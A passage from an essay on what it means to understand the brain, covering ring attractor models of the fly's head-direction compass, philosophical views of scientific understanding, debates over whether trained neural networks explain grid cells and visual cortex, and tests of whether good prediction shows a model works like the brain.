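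Suppose the activity forms a bump centred on heading φ, with r(θ) = R cos(θ − φ) for neurons within 90 degrees of φ and all others silent. The cosine part of w, averaged over the ring, gives each neuron an input of R cos(θ − φ). This equals the firing rate of each neuron in the bump, so the input replaces exactly the activity that those neurons lose. The other part of w produces an inhibition of R/π, which cancels the drive if R = πI. With a drive of 10 spikes a second, the neuron at the centre of the bump fires about 31 times a second.

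The calculation works for any φ, so the bump can rest at any heading. Two equal bumps on opposite sides of the ring could not last, because each would cancel the other's excitation.

Adding 4τv sin(θ − θ′) to w, where v is the turning speed in radians per second, makes the bump follow a turn. Neurons just ahead of the bump then receive more excitation and those behind it receive less, so the bump travels round the ring at speed v. The ring adds up turning speed to get heading, much as the oculomotor integrator adds up eye velocity to get eye position.

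Someone who understands the idea can predict a lot without solving the equation. There should be one bump, which stays in place if the animal stands still in the dark and moves if the animal turns. If an experimenter creates a strong enough bump elsewhere, the old one should disappear.

### The compass in the fly's brain

According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, researchers have not yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between head-direction neurons in mammals. The fruit fly is easier to study. Its "compass" neurons extend into the ring-shaped ellipsoid body, and their position around the ring corresponds to the fly's heading.

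In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman used calcium imaging to record these neurons in tethered flies walking in virtual surroundings. They saw a bump of activity that followed the fly's heading, even in darkness. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list other signs of a ring attractor in these results: the bump persisted without a visual cue, locked on to one of two competing cues and only occasionally switched to the other, and slid or jumped to the new position when a cue moved.

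Neurons that merely copied a heading calculated elsewhere could have produced much the same recordings. To test this possibility, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) used optogenetics to activate a chosen part of the ring while imaging the compass neurons of head-fixed flying flies. An artificial bump replaced the natural one, and the circuit then maintained it and moved it in a natural way. If the neurons had only been copying a heading, the original bump should have returned.

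The part of the equation that moves the bump also has a counterpart in the fly. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a separate population of neurons that carries signals about turning speed and, in darkness, shifts the bump through its connections with the compass neurons.

The idea also applies to other species. Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a bump of activity in the fish's hindbrain that rotates when the fish swims to one side and otherwise stays stable for many seconds. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* reports simulations in which the fly and locust circuits both worked as ring attractors, although inhibition spanned the whole ring in the fly and was more local in the locust.

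The equation leaves out vision, so it cannot predict what happens when sight and movement conflict. Experimenters can create such a conflict by making the virtual scene turn faster or slower than the fly. The bump may then follow only partly, jump or become unstable, according to the review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*.

### Is insight a reliable guide?

Many philosophers distrust the feeling of insight. Craver, whom Thompson quotes, wrote that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Wesley Salmon warned that people may also be dissatisfied with a sound explanation. Petri Ylikoski, whose work de Regt and colleagues discuss, thinks the feeling of insight harms research. He thinks peer review helps protect against this, as does the habit of putting ideas into diagrams and models that others can test.

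Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm defend the feeling of understanding. Lipton thinks it can guide scientists towards good explanations. Grimm argues that it is reliable if a person's background beliefs are accurate, because people tend to feel they understand something when it fits what they already believe. His argument is less reassuring in systems neuroscience than in a mature science, because researchers still disagree about many of the background beliefs.

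Neither de Regt nor Gao and Ganguli rely on the feeling of understanding, because researchers can directly test whether someone can predict what would happen if something changed. They can ask people who claim to understand the fly's compass what a flash of light on the far side of the ring will do, then run the experiment. The experiment is needed because people can correctly work out the consequences of a false theory.

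### Models that are partly false

Phlogiston theory is the standard example of a false theory that scientists could use. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston into the air. From this they could see at once why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air fills with phlogiston until it can't take any more. They also used the theory to explain breathing and the rusting of metals, and it helped them find new gases. Joseph Priestley called the oxygen he isolated "dephlogisticated air". But metals get heavier when they turn into what chemists then called calx, and phlogiston theorists had no generally accepted explanation for that.

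In an earlier paper, *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) concluded that understanding does not require truth, because scientists often gain it from unrealistic or even fictional models. A reviewer of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objected in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a just-so story can also be intelligible and consistent and fit the known facts. The reviewer added that such stories are even harder to exclude because de Regt lets scientists weigh agreement with the facts differently from case to case.

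A stricter definition avoids most of this problem. Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. This is close to the ability to answer what-if questions, but the answers must also be accurate. By this standard, the phlogiston chemists understood a little about burning, because they were right that it depends on air but wrong about what the air does.

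The ring equation is also false in places. It has a neuron for every possible heading, whereas a real ring has a limited number, and with most connection strengths the bump in a small ring could rest only at certain headings. This simplification doesn't affect whether there should be one bump or two, but it greatly affects predictions of how accurately a fly can remember its heading. An idealised model is safe to use as long as its users know which questions it is suited to.

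### What if the brain has no short description?

When researchers record hundreds of neurons during a task and average over many trials, a few underlying signals usually account for most of the activity. This is some evidence that neural activity is simple, but the simplicity could also come from the task. Gao and Ganguli proved that the number of signals cannot exceed what they call neuronal task complexity, roughly the number of different activity patterns that could appear during the task, given that activity changes smoothly. A monkey that only reaches in eight directions can produce few such patterns, however complicated its brain is. A harder task might reveal more signals, but recording more neurons during the same task would not.

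Simple results from simple tasks are therefore weak evidence that the brain has a short description. Thompson also warns against assuming that it does, quoting a comparison of a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer that reads zero whatever the temperature.

Tal Yarkoni, who with Westfall made the case for prediction in psychology, raised the possibility that neuroscientists could come to understand the brain collectively without realizing it, in a blog post titled *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018). If neuroscientists know 0.1% of all there is to know about the brain, they could learn the rest in 200 years by increasing their knowledge by 3.5% a year, which he finds easy to believe. But no single person could absorb that much knowledge. Neuroscientists in 2118 would still say that they barely understood the brain, and might spend years on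 questions that other people had already answered.

Yarkoni thinks this may already have happened with the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Most researchers who study it say they don't know what it does. Yarkoni replies that they do, because they know it is active when people think about themselves, their past and their future. He adds that there may be no deeper reason why these regions belong together. He compares the network to the general factor of intelligence, which can appear in test scores even if the scores depend on many unrelated mechanisms.

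He ends with a conversation in which a superintelligent machine explains to a neuroscientist how it works. The neuroscientist keeps asking for the core principles. The machine answers that there are none of the kind he wants, and that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in his head at once to follow the real explanation.

Yarkoni's argument is strong against judging understanding by scientists' own sense of it, but weaker against judging it by the ability to answer what-if questions. A surgeon couldn't use a list of the thoughts that accompany activity in the default mode network to predict how a patient would think after losing part of it, so by the second standard nobody understands the network yet. Yarkoni supports research into lower-level causes, though he expects the answers to be long.

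The what-if standard also suggests a way to test whether researchers already have an understanding they have overlooked. They could use published findings to predict the result of a new intervention, then carry out the intervention. If nobody could make the prediction even though all the necessary facts had been published, finding a shorter way to combine those facts would be progress without new data.

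The ring attractor shows that a phenomenon can have a cause simple enough for one person to understand. But the fly's compass is a favourable example, because it is a small, specialised circuit that tracks a single angle. Its simplicity is weak evidence of how often researchers will find such explanations in the human cortex.

### The limits of one person's mind

Another objection is that science should not depend on how much one person can hold in mind. Thompson reports that Lillicrap and Kording accept this limit and say that any meaningful understanding of a neural network has to fit into something like a textbook, because nobody can think about 100 trillion synapses at once. Thompson replies that the limit changes as scientists develop new concepts and tools, and that deep networks are already becoming easier to understand.

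The history of physics supports her view. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding something in physics was whether people could make a mechanical model of it. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics, but Heisenberg thought a theory could provide understanding without being visualisable. Physicists now use quantum theory every day, and Kelvin's standard would have required them to reject it.

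Although the limit moves, researchers still have to plan experiments with the concepts they have now. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (Park, de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision-making model with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Researchers can use it to predict how weaker inhibition would change a decision, test the prediction, and use any error to find the fault in the model. Park and colleagues accept that a large black-box model might predict the same decisions more accurately, but they want such models to inform interpretable ones, not replace them.

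### Why should the public pay for understanding?

Zador himself raises the hardest question for this side. The Medici paid Galileo partly to have a philosopher at court, but governments now expect something more practical. The US National Endowment for the Arts receives about $200 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together receive more than $50 billion. Zador concludes that the beauty of understanding is not why the public pays for science. He thinks the public would probably be content with predictions that nobody understood if they led to new drugs and ways of stopping seizures.

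The budgets are rough evidence, since they don't show how much money goes to research with no expected use. But the conclusion is plausible, and it means the feeling of insight can't justify much public spending.

Zador answers that understanding generalises in ways that prediction alone does not. This makes understanding valuable as a means to other goals, so the case for funding it depends on the problem. If engineers want to decode speech from one patient's motor cortex and have plenty of recordings, a theory of speech may add little. But when a disease is new or a treatment is untried, there may be no data to train a predictive model on, and researchers have to start with ideas from other research.

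Zador picked his examples knowing that they had succeeded, and he doesn't count the elegant theories that led to nothing useful. Success can also take decades. About half a century passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings and the breakthrough of convolutional networks in computer vision, and nobody who funded the recordings could have promised that result.

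## The case for explaining goals, architecture and learning rules

Engineers could use Hubel and Wiesel's idea because it can be stated in one sentence. An engineer can explain in a few minutes how to build and train a network that recognises cats, but nobody can explain as briefly how the trained network recognises them. Some researchers suspect that brains are similar, so they want neuroscientists to concentrate on what the brain learns to achieve, what structure it starts with and how experience changes its connections.

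### Why a trained network may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets millions of connection weights. Like Gao and Ganguli, they observe that researchers can have complete data on such a network and still be unable to say how it works.

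Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand such a system, and that some tasks don't seem to allow one. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to condense Go into instructional books, without much success. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable Go games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. A discovery that ruled out half of these would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take more than 5,300 such discoveries to leave a single game.

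Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Engineers have tried to shrink trained networks, for example by training a small network to imitate a large one. According to Lillicrap and Kording, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can't readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person reading one number a second would need about 28 hours to read them all, and still wouldn't know how the network worked. Even networks that only recognise handwritten digits are hard to turn into something people can read.

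Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object and have to store facts like these about each one.

The rules for building a brain could be much shorter than a description of the finished brain. Lillicrap and Kording note that the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant. Storing a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take over 16,000 times as many. They therefore want neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. For example, researchers could use optogenetics to disturb the signals that control learning, and those who map connections could look for repeated patterns that genes probably specify.

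They also reject a common comparison between the brain and a gas. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom, so some neuroscientists expect a similar summary of the brain. But the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry effects of experience from as far back as birth.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what is possible. The figure of 100,000 comes from the methods available in 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording cite a possible exception and accept that people may eventually understand such networks. The genome isn't short by human standards, since 6 billion bits is 750 megabytes. Lillicrap and Kording also set a demanding standard by requiring that a programmer could use a description of a network to write it directly, without training. A researcher who wants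 to explain one phenomenon needs much less. For example, the ring attractor explains how a fly keeps track of its heading without describing everything the fly has learned. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

### Objective, architecture and learning rule

The recipe for a trained network has three main parts. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the number of photographs the network labels correctly. The architecture is the arrangement of units and possible connections. The learning rule determines how each weight changes. The usual rule works like Bashivan and colleagues' search for images, except that it adjusts weights instead of pixels and reduces an error. The faster the error changes with a weight, the more the rule changes that weight.

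Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain also optimises objectives, and that these differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues proposed a framework for systems neuroscience in which researchers would explain a circuit by finding its objective, architecture and learning rule. *Beyond the reducing valve* adds training data as a fourth part. This matters because two networks that share the other three will learn different things from different photographs. But Lillicrap and Kording think nobody can summarise the data.

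The best-known example of such an explanation concerns V1. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a small network to represent photographs accurately while using as little activity as possible. Its objective was to minimise

(photograph − network's reconstruction of it)² + λ × total activity

where λ sets the cost of activity. Many of the units came to prefer small striped patches with a particular orientation, much as V1 cells do, although nobody had built in this preference. The model offers a reason why V1 might have such cells, which is that they are an economical way to represent natural scenes.

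In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) present deep object-recognition networks as a further step in the same direction. These networks predict V1 activity better than Olshausen and Field's model, and their later layers also predict activity in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Cao and Yamins conclude that V1 is best understood as the first stage of a system that has to recognise objects. They admit that this account is harder to reason with than a formula for striped patches.

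Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein (2020) are more doubtful that the finished network contains simple rules. In their account, which they call direct fit, a network with enough weights and enough varied examples can handle a new case because it lies between cases the network was trained on. A network trained on images of a face from thousands of angles could recognise it from an angle in between without representing any rule of geometry. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues write in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that Hasson and colleagues accept that the weights are often uninterpretable, but think such networks still help people understand the brain because networks and brains both learn by sampling widely from the world. Direct fit gives little reason to expect a network to succeed far outside the range of its training examples, so on this view the training data are an important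 part of the explanation.

### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

An objective explains a circuit only if it narrows down the circuits that could achieve it. Cao and Yamins argue that difficult objectives do this, and call the idea the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B, which means that A can't have more solutions than B. Many kinds of network could distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. If a brain and an artificial network can both do the harder task, Cao and Yamins expect them to resemble each other in ways that matter for the task.

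*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that Cao and Yamins loosened Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, which seems to call for a fairly direct match between the parts of a model and the parts of the mechanism. Cao and Yamins allow researchers to describe both systems more abstractly, as long as the description keeps the features that cause the phenomenon. A layer of a network could then correspond to a brain area even if none of the layer's units corresponded to a particular neuron.

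Cao and Yamins would rather start with difficult, natural tasks, even though these make experiments harder to control. Neuroscientists usually simplify a task as much as possible before they study it, but a simple task may have many dissimilar solutions, so a model could fit the data and still work differently from the brain.

They call the principle a tautology, and on their definition it is one. The conclusion that a brain and a network will be alike is not, because it needs several further assumptions:

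1. The brain and the network face nearly the same task.
2. They have similar resources to solve it with. A very large network may have many ways to do what a small one can do in only a few.
3. The brain has its present form because of the task. Cao and Yamins accept that a structure might instead be an accident of evolution, or the only one that an animal's genes and development allowed.
4. The solutions that remain are close together.

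The definition of difficulty doesn't guarantee the fourth assumption. If an easy task allows every whole number from 1 to 100 and a harder one allows only 1 and 100, the harder task has fewer solutions, but they are spread just as far apart. The definition also can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as recognising faces and finding the way home, because neither ability includes the other.

In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi try to replace the fourth assumption with a proof. They distinguish two kinds of similarity between layers of two networks. In weak alignment, researchers can use a linear formula to calculate one layer's activity from the other's. In strong alignment, individual units match, apart from scale.

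The proof relies on many networks setting negative values to zero before passing them on. Suppose two units in network A have values p and q, and the matching units in network B have values p + q and p − q. These layers are weakly aligned. One input gives p = −1 and q = −2, and another gives p = −2 and q = −1. A passes on (0, 0) for both inputs. B has −3 and 1 for the first input, so it passes on (0, 1), but it has −3 and −1 for the second, so it passes on (0, 0). No formula can recover B's output from A's, because A's output is the same for both inputs and B's is different. If the next layers use these units and are still weakly aligned, the units must have matched individually.

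Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two layers in a row are exactly weakly aligned, and certain technical conditions hold, then

share of A's units that match ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces any such network to use there. If a hard task needs 90 of 100 units, at least 90% must match. If an easy task needs 5, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

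A second theorem requires alignment only at the last layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is redundant, the match will almost always extend back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable". But nobody has shown that brains are minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave that for future work, along with the question of whether learning leads networks to the theorem's rare exceptions. They cite one encouraging experiment, in which Ann Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of trained recurrent networks more alike. The same tasks made the networks' connection weights less alike.

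### Do networks trained to navigate develop grid cells?

Grid cells are a test of how much an objective can explain. As a rat explores a room, a grid cell in its medial entorhinal cortex fires at places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or several places with no regular pattern.

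One theory is that grid cells help with path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported that networks trained to do this developed grid-like units, as did Andrea Banino and colleagues. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, then connected the trained networks with older models that theorists had wired by hand.

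The older models resemble the ring attractor, except that the neurons form a sheet and inhibit others only up to a certain distance, so many bumps of activity can survive. The connection between two neurons a distance x apart is

w(x) = A exp(−x²/2a²) − B exp(−x²/2b²)

where A and a are the strength and width of the excitation, and B and b those of the wider inhibition. With suitable values, the bumps settle into a regular pattern with a spacing of about 2π/k, where

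k² = [2/(b² − a²)] ln(Bb³/Aa³)

If both widths double, k halves and the spacing doubles. Without inhibition, no pattern forms. As the animal moves, the whole pattern slides across the sheet, so each neuron fires at regular intervals.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how reliably path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities, and had to report where it was. They varied the architecture, the learning method and the form of the answer, among other things. A network passed the navigation test if its error was below 10 centimetres, and they counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing.

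Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few developed grid-like units. The form of the answer made the biggest difference:

| What the network had to report | Did grid cells appear? |
|---|---|
| Map coordinates, or distance and direction | No |
| Activity of artificial place cells, each with a simple bump | No |
| The same, with a ring of inhibition of a particular shape round each bump | Yes, with suitable widths |
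| The same, but with bumps of varied size and number, as in real place cells | No |

Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with Sorscher and colleagues' own theory, in which correlations between the target outputs play the role of w(x) in the older models. Researchers who put a ring of inhibition around each target bump, which real place cells don't have, are therefore adding the feature that creates the pattern.

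Even with the favourable targets, whether grid cells appeared depended on small details. Sorscher and colleagues' papers described each target as one bell curve subtracted from another, but their code used a slightly different function. With the published formula, no grids appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues then adjusted the heights of the two curves within the range where the theory predicts grids. Only 1 of 1,086 runs scored better than networks trained with the function in the code, and two more runs with that run's settings but different random starting points did poorly. Almost every network that formed grids had a single module, and its spacing depended on the width the programmer had chosen for the targets.

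We can't infer from these counts how likely grid cells would be in nature, because the counts depend on which settings the researchers tried. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have favoured grid cells. The clearest evidence is that some networks navigated well without grid cells, which shows that path integration by itself does not require them.

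### The replies and later models

*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, disputes the claim that the result is fragile. It argues for judging the simulations against the earlier theory, which never predicted grids from every kind of target. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, a longer paper by members of the same group, gives the conditions for hexagonal grids, which include firing rates that can't be negative. It also reports that the trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

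*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answered that trained networks almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately. Their 2022 paper had already reported that most networks failed even within the range the theory allows.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that path integration produces grids only under extra conditions, so "the brain has grid cells because it needs to track position" is at best part of an explanation. Sorscher and colleagues are right that a theory can succeed by specifying when grids should appear. But if one of the conditions is a target that real place cells don't match, the theory still has to explain what provides that condition in the brain.

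Later models show that other objectives can also produce grid patterns. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), hexagonal patterns appeared robustly in a network that combined path integration with a geometric constraint on how its activity represents space. The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) learned to predict what an animal would sense next and developed both grid and place cells. These results make it harder to infer the brain's objective from its grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues had made the more general point that several objectives can share a solution and that one objective can have several solutions.

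Supporters of the contravariance principle could say that tracking position in an empty square is too easy to force a particular solution. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that path integration doesn't constrain networks enough. But if researchers call a task hard when networks resemble the brain and easy when they don't, no experiment could count against the principle. Researchers need to measure difficulty independently of that resemblance, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest m as a possible starting point.

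The grid-cell dispute also shows that networks described as doing "the same task" can have quite different outputs. A network that reports coordinates and one that reports place-cell activity both represent the animal's location, but their last layers are not linearly related. Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, so it doesn't imply that their earlier layers should match.

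### What training can reveal about a circuit

In *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2016) observe that training specifies what output a network should produce but not how it should produce it. They treat trained networks as a source of mechanistic hypotheses that researchers still have to test.

The two-sided model of the eye-position network shows why this matters for damage. Gaze holding in the model depends on the sum of s, the excitation within each side, and c, the inhibition between the sides. Suppose two animals learn to hold their gaze by reducing the same error, (s + c − 0.995)². The error changes equally fast with s and c, so the learning rule changes both by the same amount. The first animal starts with s = 0.9 and c = 0 and ends with s = 0.9475 and c = 0.0475. The second starts with s = 0.5 and c = 0.4 and ends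 with s = 0.5475 and c = 0.4475. If τ is 0.1 seconds, both animals then hold their gaze for 20 seconds.

As with the two patients described earlier, a drug that blocks inhibition between the sides would affect the animals differently, cutting the first one's holding time to 1.9 seconds and the second's to 0.22. The animals have the same objective, architecture and learning rule, so nobody could predict the difference from those alone. A researcher would need to know how each animal's circuit started out, which is rarely possible with a real brain, or measure the circuit as it is now.

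The recipe is more useful for predicting recovery. If the inhibition never returned and both animals kept learning, the same rule would raise s to 0.995 in both, and they would again hold their gaze for 20 seconds. Someone who knew the objective and the learning rule could predict this without measuring s or c. When the objective is unknown, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, propose inferring from a network's activity which states it is optimised to reach, then predicting how it should adapt if its structure changes. Their method assumes that the neurons' responses are already optimised for some goal. A prediction of how a circuit should adapt will also be wrong if the injury has damaged the animal's ability to learn.

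## Does accurate prediction show that a model works like the brain?

If a network predicts a brain area's activity better than its rivals do, many researchers take this as evidence that the network and the brain area work alike. Their reasoning is roughly:

1. A network predicts the activity of a brain area better than other networks do.
2. It probably predicts better because it works more like that area.
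3. It has a feature that the other networks lack, such as recurrent connections, which feed a unit's output back into the network.

Therefore, the brain area probably has that feature too.

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites two studies that used how well models matched brain activity as evidence about the brain's connections. One argued that the brain uses recurrent connections to recognise objects, partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons better. The other found that networks without branches or shortcuts matched brain activity best, and concluded that simple feedforward connections, which carry signals from one stage to the next, are important in the brain.

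Critics dispute the second step. Serre and Pavlick give the example of Ptolemy, whose system of circles moving on circles accurately predicted where the planets would appear, although the planets don't move that way. Good predictions are still some evidence for a model, because researchers can rule out models that predict badly, but they need other evidence to choose among the models that remain.

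### Predictions that survive interventions

One way to repair the argument is to require predictions that still hold when conditions change or somebody intervenes. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, which relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also cause headaches. An algorithm might learn to predict a patient's improvement from the headaches, because the drug causes both. If the patient then takes Tylenol, the headaches stop and the prediction fails, because the patient still moves as well as before. A prediction based on dopamine would still be right. On this view, causal relations are the predictive relations that still hold after such changes.

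The Transmitter adds that a model can pass this test without revealing the mechanism, and the two-sided model of the eye-position network shows why. Recall the two patients who both hold their gaze for 20 seconds. One has an excitation s of 0.9 within each side and an inhibition c of 0.095 between the sides, and the other has an s of 0.99 and a c of 0.005. Suppose a researcher injects currents I_L and I_R into the left and right sides and measures only the eyes. Eye position depends on D, the difference between the two sides' firing rates, which follows

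τ dD/dt = −D + (s + c)D + I_L − I_R

Only the sum of s and c matters, and it is 0.995 in both patients, so their eyes will move identically whatever current the researcher injects. A model that treats the whole network as one unit would predict the result of every such experiment, although it contains no information about the two sides.

The researcher could tell the patients apart by recording from the neurons. After a brief current into one side, the combined activity of the two sides fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − s + c). If τ is 0.1 seconds, the time constant is about 0.5 seconds in the first patient and 6.7 seconds in the second. Anyone who says that a model's predictions are invariant therefore needs to say which interventions they hold under and what the experimenter measured.

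### A network that predicted orbits

The experiment Zador cited on simulated planets tests the disputed inference in a case where researchers know the true law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. In solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

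Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned something equivalent, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

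Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample, so the task was possible.

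A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network may have had no way to learn the masses. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving it the true force at two points on each test orbit. Under the inverse-square law, a force of 8 units at distance 1 becomes 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses are. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the law they recovered, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

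Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks. But they tested what the network could easily learn next, which gives only indirect evidence of what it had already learned.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internal activity and found a fault in how its data had been encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only partly, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal activity. This makes the original result weaker evidence about transformers in general.

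Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on a simpler simulation, with coordinates as ordinary numbers and some noise in the earlier positions. They varied how many of those positions a network could use, and tested how much of the variance in different quantities a linear read-out of its internal activity could explain:

| Positions the network could use | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
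|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue it, much as Kepler did, while the network given two seems to calculate the force, as Newton did. The first network made more accurate predictions, because noise in a few positions matters less when there are many others. A researcher who chose between the networks by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

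A read-out can find information that the network ignores, so this doesn't prove that either network uses the quantity in question. An intervention would be a better test. Suppose something pushed the planet onto a new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, while a network that uses only the last two positions could be right again after two observations. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would perform better in unfamiliar cases.

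### Can researchers recognise the right architecture?

Neuroscientists have no established theory of the visual cortex against which to check a model. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the brain with a known artificial network and testing whether the usual comparisons could identify it.

They had first scored networks with very different designs on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. In V2 (the area after V1), V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, the standard deviation of the networks' scores was only between 0.016 and 0.023. V1 was the only area where some networks clearly did better, and those networks had a first stage designed to imitate V1. Either the other designs were about equally good models of the brain, or the test couldn't distinguish between them.

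To find out which, Han and colleagues used each of six networks in turn as a stand-in for the brain. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others were a transformer, a network with recurrent connections called CORnet-S, and one called MLP-Mixer that combines information across patches of the image. The candidate models included one with the same design as the stand-in, usually trained from different random starting weights. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the stand-in as if they were recorded neurons, and showed the networks 3,200 images of objects. They then fitted a linear readout from each candidate to predict the sampled units' responses, as in an ordinary encoding model.

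The test was easier than any experiment on a brain, because the correct design was among the candidates and the artificial neurons had no noise. The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three networks. In one case CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18, a convolutional network, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

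Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment, which compares how two networks' responses vary across a set of images without fitting a readout to each unit. It always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when they included every unit in a layer instead of a sample.

The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the correct design stood out with

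index = (correct design's score − average of the others) / (correct design's score + average of the others)

If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.7, the index is 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07. The index was higher for realistic pictures than for textures and noise, the type of image Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. Part of the difference may come from the number of images, because the researchers had only 135 images of textures and noise and at least 3,000 of every other kind.

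In practice, no candidate model matches the brain exactly, and researchers usually want to know about some general feature. Han and colleagues therefore removed the exact match from the candidates and tested whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention, the operation that lets each image patch in a transformer draw on any other patch. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks. The two groups' scores overlapped for most layers. For seven layers of one convolutional target, the groups' centered kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly.

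They found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted the units of another AlexNet. If even a model with the correct design scores no higher than that, a better score on this kind of test may not be possible, and the test can do little more to identify the right model.

Cao and Yamins could reply with the contravariance principle. If a hard task makes different networks alike, a test that scores them similarly may be correct. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a network and the brain transform images similarly. It doesn't support the inference that the brain has recurrent connections, because that requires networks with and without them to score differently.

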